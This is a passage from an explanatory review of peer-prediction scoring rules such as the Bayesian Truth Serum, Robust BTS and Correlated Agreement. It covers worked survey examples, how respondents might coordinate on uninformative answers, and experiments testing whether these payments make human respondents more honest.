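The respondent's pay doesn't depend on what is inferred about her own experience, so she has no reason to distort either forecast. She only needs to expect other people's forecasts to rise after a good experience and fall after a bad one, and doesn't need to know their priors. Witkowski and Parkes show that forecasts move this way for any prior under which there are at least two possible levels of quality and good and bad experiences are both always possible.

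Before tasting the coffee, office workers forecast 76% "yes". Afterwards, those who like it forecast 78% and those who don't forecast 70%. Warehouse workers forecast 44% beforehand, then 47% if they like it and 41% if they don't. In both buildings, the direction of the change shows whether a person likes the coffee, while the level mainly shows where she works, so the earlier forecast is needed to detect her taste. Some of these changes are only two or three points, and a form that offered steps of ten could hide them. A customer who dislikes every new coffee would forecast 60% both times, so her forecasts would provide no information about this one.

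In a second version, the buyer reports her experience directly instead of making another forecast. That is easier for her, but the shop has to know a lower bound on how much anyone's forecast would differ between a good and a bad experience. In the canteen, the difference is 8 points for office workers and 6 for warehouse workers, so a lower bound of 5 would be safe.

Both versions work only for questions with two answers, and the owner has to reach people before they have the experience they will report on. A hotel can ask when a guest books, and a journal can ask reviewers after showing them only the abstract. An opinion poll can't do this, as Witkowski and Parkes acknowledge, because people already have their opinions when the pollster arrives.

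### Feelings that are finer than the answers

All these methods treat "yes" and "no" as the only two things a respondent could feel, but one customer may love the new coffee and another may only just prefer it. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study what happens when signals lie on a continuous scale and respondents must report them as "high" or "low". They assume that a teacher, for example, announces a threshold for essays, and that each grader should answer "high" if her impression is above it.

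Paying graders for agreement can give those near the threshold a reason to misreport. Suppose impressions follow a bell curve with an average of zero, with half the variance coming from the essay and half from the individual grader. If the teacher sets the threshold at 0.1, a grader with an impression of 0.11 should say "high". But she sees only a 48% chance that another grader's impression is above 0.1, so she expects to earn more by saying "low". Once graders like her switch, the effective threshold rises and the graders just above it have the same reason to switch, until everyone says "low".

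Asking for forecasts prevents that collapse but doesn't let the teacher choose the threshold. Frongillo and colleagues analysed the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a variant of BTS for small groups. If the teacher sets a standard so high that only 16% of impressions meet it, a grader whose impression falls just short forecasts that 28% of graders will say "high" for this essay, and she expects the others to forecast 22% on average. She therefore expects "high" to be more common than forecast, so she expects a higher reward for saying "high" even though her own impression falls short.

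As more graders do the same, the standard falls until half of all impressions count as "high". In the bell-curve model, this is the only stable outcome. The answers still carry information, but "high" now means "above average" instead of what the teacher intended. Frongillo and colleagues found a similar result in two methods that compare reports across several tasks.

Their remedy is to ask for more detail than the final decision needs. Graders might choose between low, medium and high, and the teacher then decides whether "medium" counts as a pass. With suitable payments, this gives the teacher several stable thresholds to choose from instead of one. They developed it for a method that compares answers across tasks and doesn't ask for forecasts, so a survey owner can't assume it would work equally well with BTS.

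## Choosing a scoring rule for small groups and for groups that may coordinate

The incentives described so far depend on each respondent expecting the others to be honest. Suppose a customer expects everyone else to say "yes" to every coffee without tasting it. Her own opinion of a coffee then doesn't help her predict their answers, so she may have no reason to report it. If everyone reasons this way, the group is in an uninformative equilibrium, where the answers carry no information. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Waggoner and Chen that peer-prediction rules always have at least one such equilibrium. The survey's owner can't remove it, but can choose a rule that rewards it less than honesty.

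### What a group earns by ignoring its signals

Under BTS, respondents in an uninformative equilibrium score as well on average as honest respondents. Suppose every customer flips a coin to choose an answer and forecasts that half will say "yes". In a large group, each answer's actual and forecast shares are both 50%, so every score is zero. Honest customers also average zero, because the scores always sum to zero. But honest customers have to taste the coffee first, so anyone who finds that a nuisance would prefer to flip a coin.

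Total scores are also zero if everyone says "yes" and forecasts 99% "yes", because the information score, ln(1 / 0.99) = +0.01, cancels the prediction score of −0.01. Unanimity is less stable if the form allows more extreme forecasts. Suppose 99 of 100 customers say "yes" and forecast 99.9%. If the remaining customer says "no", that answer is about ten times as common as forecast, and she scores about +2.3. If the form didn't allow forecasts below 1%, she would gain nothing by saying "no".

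The tie between honesty and coin-flipping comes from the prediction score, since honest customers have an average information score of about +0.07 and coin-flippers have zero. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that Prelec proved in general that no equilibrium of BTS has a higher expected information score than honesty. Other equilibria may have the same score, however, and the proof requires an infinite number of respondents.

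Paying for the information score alone would be a mistake, because a group could agree to say "yes" and forecast 1% "yes", which would give everyone a score of +4.6, or $6.91 at $1.50 per point. In a large group, it is safer to keep the prediction score but set its weight α below 1. At α = 0.5, honest customers average about +0.04 and coin-flippers still get zero. The colluding group would average +2.3, but each member could gain another 2.3 by secretly forecasting 99%, so members would probably break the agreement unless they could watch each other.

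Under the 2005 peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues, giving the same answer can pay more than honesty. Suppose the canteen knows how popular hits and flops are, uses the logarithmic rule, and pays each customer $2 plus $1 per point. Her payment depends on her own answer and on the answer of one other customer, her peer:

| Her answer | Peer says "yes" | Peer says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | $1.59 | $0.90 |
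| "No" | $1.31 | $1.31 |

Honest customers earn $1.34 on average. If all customers instead say "yes" without tasting anything, each earns $1.59, and one who switched to "no" would earn $1.31.

Changing the payment amounts can't solve this problem as long as there are two answers and one peer. For honesty to be an equilibrium, a customer who likes the coffee must expect to earn more by saying "yes", and one who dislikes it must expect to earn more by saying "no". The two customers differ only in how likely they think the peer is to say "yes", so matching the peer must pay more than not matching, whatever the peer says. Honest customers sometimes fail to match, but a unanimous group never does, so at least one of the two unanimous answers must pay more than honesty. Shnayder and colleagues credit this result to Jurca and Faltings.

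Comparing each report with those of several peers gives the owner more freedom. Kong and colleagues prove that, when there are two possible answers, a well-chosen scoring rule and a small change to the method can give honest reporting a higher score than any other equilibrium. The owner still has to know the prior, and the prior has to favor one answer.

That last condition is needed because a group can also swap the labels of its answers, which is an equilibrium under BTS too. The owner then receives exactly the reports that an honest group with the opposite tastes would have sent, so the swapped answers get the same scores as honest ones. The owner has a chance of noticing only if they already know something about the question, such as that most people like new coffees. Shnayder and colleagues don't think this matters much in practice, because people would have to coordinate on the swap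 and would earn no more than by telling the truth.

### An experiment in which players learned to coordinate

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people find uninformative equilibria in practice. They recruited American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and told them a story about children collecting sweets at Halloween. The children visit one of two equally likely types of house. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets in one type and 70% in the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet, and a clown then pays the children according to what they claim to have received.

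The same groups of three or four played this game for 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player received $1 plus their average payment per round. The researchers used a method by Jurca and Faltings that includes the 2005 peer-prediction method as a special case, and they showed players the full table of payments.

In the first version, two matching claims of M&M's paid $1.50 and two matching claims of gummy bears paid $1.20. At the start, in 8% of groups, everyone claimed M&M's regardless of what they had received. By the end, this was true of about 46% of groups, and only about 5% were honest. Players earned $1.13 per round on average, compared with $0.91 if everyone had been honest.

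The other versions were attempts to make coordination harder or less rewarding:

| Payment | Games | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | 103 | About 46% of groups ended by always claiming M&M's |
| Matching on either sweet pays $1.50 | 104 | 36% ended by always claiming gummy bears |
| Four players, and anyone in a unanimous group gains by switching | 103 | Fewer than 5% settled on a fixed 3–1 split, and none on honesty |
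| Four players, and unanimity pays only $0.15 | 103 | Fewer than 2% became unanimous, and none became honest |
| Flat $0.90 per round, playing alone | 411 | Two-thirds of players were truthful throughout |

In the second version, players seem to have chosen gummy bears because these were slightly more common, at 55% of sweets. The third and fourth versions prevented unanimity, but only 20% and 16% of their players, respectively, were truthful throughout, compared with two-thirds of those on flat pay. More than half of the players in the third version used a strategy close to random, perhaps because the payment table was hard to understand.

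These results come from a setting that favoured coordination. Players had many rounds to learn, always with the same partners, and Gao and colleagues told them that any claim was acceptable. Kong and colleagues point out that nobody told the players that honesty was an equilibrium, whereas the owner of a real survey would have good reason to tell respondents this. Reporting a sweet also took no effort, which Lehmann argues gave flat pay an advantage it would lose in a task that requires work.

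The comparison with flat pay also doesn't isolate the effect of payment, because those players were alone and saw nobody else's claims. Gao and colleagues did not test BTS either. Shnayder and colleagues cite an experiment by Faltings and others in which coordination didn't appear to be a problem, possibly because there were many possible answers and so no obvious one to agree on. The experiment by Gao and colleagues is still good evidence that people can find a profitable uninformative equilibrium without talking to each other, if they play repeatedly and can see what it pays.

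### Using several questions to detect empty agreement

When two people agree about one coffee, the owner can't tell whether they both liked it or both say "yes" to everything. With answers about several coffees, she can. People who always say "yes" agree just as often when one is talking about one coffee and the other about a different one. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, turned this into a payment rule for questions with two answers:

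1. Choose a coffee that both customers rated, and give each of them one point if their answers match.
2. Choose one other coffee for the first customer and a different one for the second, and take away a point if those two answers match.

In the coffee example, two honest customers agree about the same coffee 68% of the time if it is a hit (0.8² + 0.2²) and 52% of the time if it is a flop (0.4² + 0.6²), an average of 60%. Their answers about different coffees are unrelated, and each customer says "yes" 60% of the time, so those answers match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Honest customers therefore each earn 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08 points per coffee on average.

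Two customers who always say "yes" earn 1 − 1 = 0, and two who flip coins earn 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A customer who ignores the coffee earns zero on average even if her peer is honest, because her answers match his equally often on the same coffee and on different ones. If she needs 20 cents to make tasting a coffee worth the trouble, the canteen has to pay more than $2.50 per point. Adding one point to every score prevents negative payments.

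Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, give a version that uses every possible comparison instead of choosing coffees at random. It takes the average agreement over the same questions and subtracts the average agreement over all pairs of different questions. Suppose Ann and Ben rate five coffees:

| | Coffee 1 | Coffee 2 | Coffee 3 | Coffee 4 | Coffee 5 |
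|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

They agree about four of the five coffees, or 80%. There are 20 ways to pair one of Ann's answers with Ben's answer about a different coffee, and 8 of these pairs match, or 40%. Each therefore scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If Ann had said "yes" five times, she would have matched Ben in 40% of the pairs about the same coffee and 40% of the pairs about different coffees, and scored zero.

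Raters with better judgement earn more points. Suppose half of a set of images are offensive and a rater's peers classify them correctly 90% of the time. She earns 0.32 points per image if she is equally accurate, 0.08 if she is right 60% of the time, and nothing if she guesses. Raters earn fewer points if nearly all the images are of one kind. If only 5% were offensive, the rater who earned 0.32 would earn about 0.06, and the owner would have to pay more per point to keep raters working.

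Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no other equilibrium pays more than careful, honest work, although swapping the labels pays the same. They also show that careful honesty is essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance, however small, that each question has a rater who is bound to answer honestly and is right more than half the time. The owner doesn't need to know who these raters are.

Scores from a single pair of customers are too noisy for screening individuals. With the two-step rule, the owner would need more than 800 comparisons to tell an honest coffee customer from a random clicker while keeping each kind of error at 5%. If the owner compares each customer with everyone else and uses all the questions to estimate how often people agree by chance, about 60 coffees are enough. That is close to the 56 needed with BTS, and nobody has to make a forecast.

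The method's main weakness is that it requires questions that look alike until the respondent examines them. Suppose half the coffees come in red packets, and everyone says "yes" to those and "no" to the rest. They always agree about the same coffee but match only half the time on different ones, so they score 0.5 points per coffee, six times what they would score by answering honestly. Shnayder and colleagues describe this problem, citing later work by Gao and others, who suggest checking a random fraction of the reports against the truth. That is possible when respondents are identifying offensive images. It isn't possible when they are reporting their tastes, though a canteen could at least hide the packets.

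Respondents also mustn't know which questions will earn points and which will lose them. Shnayder and colleagues therefore present the questions to each person in a random order and choose the comparisons afterwards.

### Several questions with more than two answers

When the list of answers is longer, counting only identical answers as agreement can encourage people to merge similar ones. Suppose customers rate each coffee "good", "poor" or "bad". The table shows the chance that two honest customers would give each pair of answers about the same coffee, with the chance for different coffees in brackets.

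| First customer | Second: "good" | Second: "poor" | Second: "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 30% (16%) | 5% (12%) | 5% (12%) |
| "Poor" | 5% (12%) | 15% (9%) | 10% (9%) |
| "Bad" | 5% (12%) | 10% (9%) | 15% (9%) |

Two honest customers give the same answer 60% of the time when they rate the same coffee and 34% of the time when they rate different ones, so each earns the difference, 0.26, on average. But when one customer answers "poor", another rating the same coffee is slightly more likely than usual to answer "bad", so if everyone who would answer "poor" says "bad" instead, the average payment rises to 0.28. The owner can then no longer tell poor coffees from bad ones.

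Shnayder and colleagues prove that the simple rule is safe if each signal makes every other signal less likely. That may hold for a question about whether an animal swims, flies or walks, but it rarely holds for grades. In the 325,523 peer assessments they examined from 17 online courses, the condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

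Their alternative, Correlated Agreement, counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together on the same question more often than by chance. "Poor" and "bad" then count as a match, so honest respondents score the full 0.28 and gain nothing by merging the two. No strategy can score higher than honest reporting, because honest reports already get credit for every pair that is more common than chance and for no others. Uninformative answers still score zero on average.

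However, merging doesn't lower a customer's payment either, because "poor" and "bad" match exactly the same answers. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), when the others are honest, honesty is strictly best if and only if no two answers have the same pattern of matches. In the online courses, only about half of the questions met this condition.

Correlated Agreement needs only two people and three questions if the owner knows which pairs of answers are positively correlated, even if she doesn't know how strongly. If she has to learn the pairs from the reports, she needs many more questions. To prevent people from influencing their own scoring, Shnayder and colleagues split the questions in two and use each half to decide what counts as agreement in the other. They prefer rules that ask only for answers, because they think forecasts are awkward to collect and people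 are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

### Robust BTS for as few as three people

In a small survey with only one question, BTS can reward lying, as it does for a customer in a group of three who likes the coffee. Witkowski and Parkes designed the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum to make honesty strictly best in any group of three or more. It asks for the same two responses as BTS but works only for questions with two possible answers.

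To score Ann, the owner uses two other people, Bob and Carl:

1. Take Bob's forecast of "yes" and measure its distance from 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer.
2. Move his forecast up by that distance if Ann said "yes", and down by the same distance if she said "no".
3. Score the moved forecast *y* against Carl's answer with the quadratic rule from the camera example: 2*y* − *y*² for "yes" and 1 − *y*² for "no".
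4. Score Ann's own forecast against Carl's answer in the same way, and add the two scores.

The owner then scores Bob using Carl's forecast and Ann's answer, and Carl using Ann's forecast and Bob's answer. Suppose Ann and Carl like the coffee and each forecast 67% "yes", while Bob dislikes it and forecasts 50%.

| Person scored | Answer | Borrowed forecast | Moved to | Peer's answer | Score for answer | Score for forecast | Total |
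|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | "Yes" | 50% (Bob) | 100% | "Yes" (Carl) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.89 |
| Bob | "No" | 67% (Carl) | 33% | "Yes" (Ann) | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1.31 |
| Carl | "Yes" | 67% (Ann) | 100% | "No" (Bob) | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Ann and Carl gave the same answer and forecast but have very different totals, because chance strongly affects scores in a group of three. On average, someone who likes the coffee scores 0.67 for answering "yes" and 0.58 for "no". Someone who dislikes it scores 0.63 for "no" and 0.50 for "yes".

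Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss from a wrong forecast is the square of its distance from the true belief, so the closer of two forecasts has the higher expected score. The proof relies on this property, which the logarithmic rule doesn't have.

Suppose Bob likes the coffee and forecasts a 67% chance that Carl will say "yes". Someone who knew both Bob's taste and Ann's would put the chance at 72% if Ann likes the coffee too, and 56% if she doesn't. Bob's forecast is between these figures because it reflects his taste but not hers. If Ann likes the coffee, moving Bob's forecast up to 100% puts it 28 points from 72%, while moving it down to 33% puts it 39 points away. If she dislikes it, 33% is closer to the correct figure of 56%. The same is true when Bob dislikes the coffee, so Ann does best to answer honestly even if she doesn't know Bob's taste.

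Every total is between 0 and 2, even if someone forecasts 0% or 100%, so nobody can owe money and the owner knows the most she could have to pay. She can also score people in groups of three and publish each group's answers before the next group arrives.

Robust BTS does not discourage coordination. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that the highest possible reward goes to people who all give the same answer. If Ann, Bob and Carl all say "yes" and forecast 100%, each scores 2, while honest customers average about 1.42. Witkowski and Parkes offer a partial remedy for groups of four or more. The owner sets a fixed budget, leaves out one person at random, scores the others, and gives whatever remains to the person left out. With four people and a budget of $6 at $1 per point, the average payment is $1.50 whatever they report, so coordination pays the group the same as honesty.

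Moving a forecast up or down works only when there is a single percentage to move. According to Lehmann, Radanovic and Faltings extended the method in 2013 to longer lists of answers, still with as few as three people. A rule can also work without the shift. Suppose that when Ann's answer matches Bob's, the owner gives her one point divided by the share Bob forecast for that answer. If Ann likes the coffee, she expects 0.667 / 0.667 = 1 point for "yes" and 0.333 / 0.5 = 0.67 for "no". If she dislikes it, she expects 1 point for "no" and 0.75 for "yes".

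This calculation works for any number of answers, but it requires a condition called self-prediction, which means that people whose honest answer is X must predict a higher share of X answers than everyone else does. The condition would fail if customers who find the coffee too bitter made the same forecasts as those who find it too weak.

### Rewarding rare matches

The Peer Truth Serum, another rule by Radanovic, Faltings and colleagues, also divides the reward for a match, in this case by how common the answer is. The owner measures this across many similar questions instead of asking for forecasts. In the canteen, 60% of answers are "yes", so matching a peer on "yes" pays 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 points and matching on "no" pays 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. A customer who likes the coffee expects 1.11 points for "yes" and 0.83 for "no", while one who dislikes it expects 0.83 for "yes" and 1.25 for "no". *Stochastically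 Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes the rule as a generalisation of paying for agreement that requires only self-prediction.

The owner has to measure the shares from the same respondents' current answers. Customers who all say "yes" then earn 1 / 1 = 1 point each, less than the honest average of 1.17. If she used last year's shares, customers could all say "no" and earn 2.5. In a small group, one person's answers also noticeably change the shares, so the guarantee depends on having many respondents. Lehmann cites two trials, one with students grading each other's work and one with online workers, in which the quality of the answers improved slightly but significantly. It isn't clear whether the participants understood the rule.

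*The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) proposes a similar reward. The owner looks at how often two people agree on each answer and divides the reward by the square root of that frequency. Two honest customers both say "yes" for 40% of coffees and both say "no" for 20%, so a match on "yes" earns 1.58 points and a match on "no" earns 2.24. Honest customers earn 1.08 points on average, compared with 1 if everyone always gives the same answer or everyone flips a coin. Lehmann points out that the rule is unsuitable for fine scales, because two people who estimate a probability at 8% and 9% get nothing.

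### Choice matching, markets and reciprocal scoring

Choice matching rewards people partly for how accurately others who gave the same answer respond to a second question. That question can be a forecast of other people's answers or anything else the owner can score, as long as respondents expect people who share their view to answer it more like they would than people with other views.

Finding such a question can be difficult. Lehmann describes a study by Zawojska and Krawczyk, who asked Warsaw residents how much they would pay for new solar panels in the city. The second question was how much of 1,000 zloty they would give to reforestation. The final donation depended partly on what others with a similar answer about solar panels chose to give. For honesty to be the best strategy, people had to believe that those who would pay more for solar panels would also give more to reforestation.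 In a survey, only 54% expected this, and 25% expected the opposite.

The donations also gave people a reason to lie. Participants could keep whatever they didn't donate. A keen supporter of reforestation could therefore claim to care little about solar panels in order to join a group that gave less. Her own generous choice would raise that group's donations, and she could also donate the money she received. Participants said they understood the survey less well with choice matching than without it.

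Using forecasts of the answers in choice matching removes the need to find a suitable second question, but it leaves the method open to coordination. If everyone says "yes" and forecasts 100%, every prediction score is zero, the highest possible, while honest forecasts score slightly below zero.

A Bayesian market, which Baillon proposed in 2017, replaces the forecast with a bet. The canteen sells an asset whose value depends on the share of customers who buy it, so if 70% buy, it is worth 70 cents. At a price of 60 cents, a customer who likes the coffee expects 67% to buy and gains about 7 cents on average by buying. A customer who dislikes it expects 50% to buy and gains 10 cents on average by selling. The canteen takes the other side of every trade, so it pays for these gains.

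The bet, a close relative of peer betting, is easier to explain than BTS, but the price has to lie between the two groups' expectations. At 70 cents everyone in the canteen should sell, and at 45 cents everyone should buy. A researcher with a new question may not know the right range, and a single market handles only two answers. Customers can also profit by coordinating. If they all buy at 60 cents, the asset is worth a dollar and each gains 40 cents, and if they all sell, it is worth nothing and each gains 60 cents.

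Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, is meant for numerical estimates. The owner randomly divides people into groups and rewards each group for how close its median estimate is to another group's. Lehmann describes this as paying for agreement between groups. People have more reason to report what they know if they expect the other group's median to be close to the truth. An expert with information that nobody else has may still keep it to herself, since it is unlikely to affect the other group's median.

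Karger and colleagues tested the idea with 1,284 people who each made ten forecasts. Some were told that they would earn most by predicting the estimates of "superforecasters", a separate team with a record of accuracy. They were significantly more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy, and about as accurate as people scored against the real outcomes. But they couldn't coordinate with the team and probably believed that it knew more than they did, so two ordinary groups scored against each other might do worse. An owner who can recruit a few outsiders with their own reasons to be careful could score respondents against the outsiders' answers to make coordination less profitable.

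### Comparing the rules

If respondents can judge many similar items, the rules that compare different questions protect best against coordination. For a single question about a subject nobody has studied, BTS suits a large group and Robust BTS suits a small one. With either rule, it is better if respondents don't know each other and don't see any scores until the end. Each rule's guarantees in the table also depend on its assumptions about respondents' beliefs.

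| Rule | People needed | Possible answers | Questions needed | Asks for a forecast? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 peer prediction | 2 or more | 2 or more | 1 | No, but the owner must know the prior | Honesty is a strict equilibrium, but unanimity can pay more |
| BTS | A large group | 2 or more | 1 | Yes | Honesty is a strict equilibrium, and with α = 1 every pattern of answers has the same average total |
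| Robust BTS | 3 or more | 2 | 1 | Yes | Honesty is a strict equilibrium, but unanimity pays the maximum |
| Robust BTS, extended | 3 or more | 2 or more | 1 | Yes | Honesty is an equilibrium |
| Choice matching | Several per answer | 2 or more | 1, plus a second that can be scored | Usually | Honesty is an equilibrium if people who share a view answer the second question most alike |
| Bayesian market | A large group | 2 | 1 | No, a bet | Honesty is an equilibrium at a suitable price, but unanimity pays more |
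| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 2 or more | 2 | 3 or more | No | No equilibrium pays more than honesty, and uninformative answers average zero |
| Correlated Agreement | 2 or more | 2 or more | 3, or many if the owner must learn which answers go together | No | No strategy pays more than honesty, and uninformative answers average zero |
| Peer Truth Serum | A large group | 2 or more | Many across the group | No | Honesty is the best-paid equilibrium under self-prediction |
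| Square Root Agreement Rule | A large group | 2 or more | Many | No | Honesty is the best-paid equilibrium |
| Reciprocal scoring | 2 groups | Numerical estimates | 1 | No, only the estimate itself | Honesty pays if people expect the other group's median to be near the truth |

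## What people do when they are paid this way

The guarantees in that table assume that respondents know how their answers affect their pay. Few survey takers could work this out from a formula with a logarithm and a geometric mean, so the owner has to decide what to tell them. She can explain the payments in full, promise that honest answers earn more without saying how, or explain nothing and show people what each answer earned.

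Most researchers who have tested BTS assured respondents that honest answers would earn them the most, without explaining the method. According to Lehmann, Prelec recommended this approach. Weaver and Prelec add that the details might confuse respondents or encourage them to game the system.

### Promising that honesty pays

Weaver and Prelec's first experiment with real and invented items had 133 participants at two universities. In the BTS groups, the top scorers received $25 bonuses, and participants read that the scoring rewarded honest answers, that an MIT professor had invented it and that *Science* had published it. In the other groups, a random third of participants received the bonuses, and the instructions only asked people to be as honest as they could. Participants in one BTS group and one of the other groups also earned ten cents for each item they said they recognized.

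Students took the second experiment online. The BTS groups read much the same promise and earned money for each point of information score, while the other groups earned a flat 25 cents per item. The extra payment per claim was also 25 cents. The table shows the share of items that participants claimed to recognise.

| Payment | Real items, first experiment | Invented items, first experiment | Real items, second experiment | Invented items, second experiment |
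|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive tied to answers | 58% | 20% | 58% | 24% |
| Extra payment per claim | 71% | 42% | 77% | 55% |
| BTS | 57% | 14% | 54% | 13% |
| BTS and extra payment per claim | 57% | 14% | 56% | 16% |

The extra payment more than doubled the rate of false claims when it was the only incentive, but hardly changed it in the BTS groups. BTS also reduced false claims when nobody had a financial reason to exaggerate. In the first experiment, the BTS groups spent almost a minute longer on the survey (7:23 versus 6:28), so some of the improvement probably came from people answering more carefully.

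Some of the drop in claimed recognition may also have come from caution. In the second experiment, participants claimed to recognize 46 of the 60 items less often under BTS. Claims to recognize Vicente Fox, a former president of Mexico, fell by 19 percentage points. One of the largest drops, 27 points, was for "capacitance", which Weaver and Prelec list as an invented term but is a real one in electronics. Still, claims fell by 11 points for invented items and by only 4 for real ones, so participants weren't just answering "no" more often regardless of the item.

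BTS payments also led to fewer false claims than an oath did. Weaver and Prelec asked one group of students to sign an oath on their honour to tell the truth, and gave another group BTS payments and the usual explanation. Both groups earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. The oath group claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% in the BTS group. The comparison favoured BTS, because honesty cost the oath group money, while the BTS group had reason to think it would earn them more. The experiment also didn't include a group with neither an oath nor BTS, so it can't show whether the oath had any effect.

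The same method seemed to work on a question about generosity. People often say they would give more to a good cause than they actually give, which economists call hypothetical bias. In Weaver and Prelec's last experiment, 114 people voted on whether to donate $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. In one group the majority's decision was binding, and each member would receive the $4 if the majority voted against donating. The other groups voted hypothetically.

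| Group | Voted to donate |
|---|---|
| Binding vote | 44% |
| Hypothetical vote | 76% |
| Hypothetical vote with BTS | 47% |
| Hypothetical vote with BTS, after practice on another survey | 50% |

BTS probably reduced the bias, but a substantial part of it could have remained. Weaver and Prelec conclude that BTS eliminated the bias, but their samples were too small to show that. Each group had only about 28 people if the groups were of similar size, so the three-point gap between the binding vote and the first BTS vote has a margin of error of about 26 points either way.

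An earlier laboratory experiment found that substantial hypothetical bias remained under BTS. Barrage and Lee (2010), in *A penny for your thoughts*, told students what BTS was for and that it might work, but not why, an approach they called "faith-based". Lehmann reports that, averaged over two public goods, 40% voted to donate when the vote was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical with BTS. Warning students about hypothetical bias worked as well as BTS, which seemed to affect only women and inexperienced participants. Weaver and Prelec can't explain why their result was better, but suggest that the instructions may be the reason.

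In the largest test, Frank and colleagues asked 3,854 online workers to flip a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Workers who were not promised a bonus for truthfulness reported 57% heads. Those who had read about an algorithm for detecting truthfulness and a bonus for high scorers reported 53%. If people lied only by reporting tails as heads, they did so for about 14% of their tails without the promise and 6% with it. Raising a comparison group's pay to match the expected bonus did not make that group more honest.

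### Questions with less reason to lie

In most of these experiments, people had a clear reason to give false answers. A promise might do less when people have no such reason. In *Incentives in surveys*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) asked people about their health and well-being, with BTS payments for some of them. The payments made no difference to the answers in an ordinary survey. The researchers then introduced a bias by preselecting one answer, which a lazy respondent could leave unchanged. In this version, BTS reduced the bias towards the preselected answer on the well-being questions, though Lehmann describes the reduction as slight.

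Schoenegger and Verheyen found no clear effect on philosophical opinions. An earlier study by Schoenegger had reported that BTS changed the answers to four of seven questions. To find out why, the two researchers randomly assigned 706 people to four groups:

- The first group received ordinary pay and made its forecasts after answering all the questions.
- The second received the BTS promise, made a forecast alongside each answer and could earn a bonus.
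- The third had the same chance of a bonus, but its instructions mentioned only the "quality" of responses.
- The fourth made a forecast alongside each answer but could not earn a bonus.

The BTS group's answers did not differ significantly from the first group's on any of the seven questions, though one difference missed the threshold by less than 0.00001. Some of the other comparisons were significant in the planned tests, but none was in tests that allowed for chance variation in both groups. The study could reliably detect only effects about as large as those in the earlier one, so a smaller effect is possible. It is also unclear what dishonesty BTS could have removed, since few people have much to gain by misstating their views on determinism.

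People have more to hide on sensitive subjects, but researchers usually can't tell which answers are true. In the 2012 survey that paid its rewards to charity, John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists about ten questionable research practices. Some of them received a link to Prelec's paper and an assurance that the scoring rewarded truthful answers. According to Lehmann, this group admitted to slightly more than the others. He also cites a 2014 study by Loughran and others, in which people who had read such an assurance said they were more willing to commit offences such as drunk driving.

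Later research on the same subject provides less evidence about the promise. *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia* (van de Schoot, Winter and colleagues, 2021) gave 198 Dutch PhD candidates an introduction meant to encourage truthful answers, then asked about practices such as "gift authorship" (naming a co-author who contributed nothing). Of these candidates, 31% admitted to gift authorship. On average, they thought that 40% of their colleagues had done it and that 42% of those colleagues would admit it. If only 42% of those who had done it admitted it, the true figure would be about 73%. The researchers took the geometric mean of the three estimates and arrived at 46%.

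Answers from 127 Belgian candidates were similar. But everyone read the same introduction, so we can't tell whether reading it made anyone more honest. The 73% figure also depends entirely on how well people can guess how candid their colleagues are.

The clearest contrary result comes from Neville and Williams (2025), who asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements about social hierarchy, sexism and old age that many people would find objectionable. Agreement was lower with the promise of bonuses than without it. Neville and Williams had expected the promise to increase agreement, because people would stop hiding unpopular views. Paying half the bonus money midway through, to show that the bonuses were real, made no significant difference.

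Neville and Williams conclude that the method's value for sensitive questions is in serious doubt. However, respondents could also have agreed less because they answered more carefully. Someone who clicks at random on a five-point scale averages three, so if most attentive people reject the statements, fewer random clicks would mean less agreement. The study deliberately had no attention checks, so careless respondents stayed in the sample. Either way, the result casts doubt on the usual practice of treating more admissions as more honesty, because random clicks can also increase the number of people who seem to admit something that few have done.

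### Whether the promise or the scoring did the work

Lehmann argues that most of these studies tested what he calls the "intimidation method" rather than BTS. The method is to tell people that honesty will earn them the most, without explaining how. He thinks it works and has much better experimental support than BTS or any of the other scoring rules he reviewed.

The objection is hard to dispute for Weaver and Prelec's first experiment. Participants saw their total score only after the survey, so the formula couldn't have affected their answers. The same is true of the promise-only groups in Frank and colleagues' study and of Schoenegger and Verheyen's BTS group. Their null result is therefore also evidence about the promise, and little evidence about how people would respond to the scores themselves.

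The coin experiment also lacked stochastic relevance, which BTS needs. Everyone knows that a fair coin lands heads half the time, so a person whose coin lands tails learns nothing about anyone else's coin. BTS therefore gave people no reason to report their flips honestly. Participants who reported more heads did expect more heads from others, but their readiness to cheat explains this better than their coins do. Frank and colleagues concede that the promise may work only as a threat, and that "the threat of an angry god" might do as well.

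In the donation experiment, the scores favoured the answer that BTS was supposed to discourage. Among people with BTS and no practice, a vote to donate had an information score of +0.35 and a vote against had −0.10. Yet far fewer of them voted to donate than in the ordinary hypothetical vote. The scores would have pushed them the other way, so the promise must have changed their votes.

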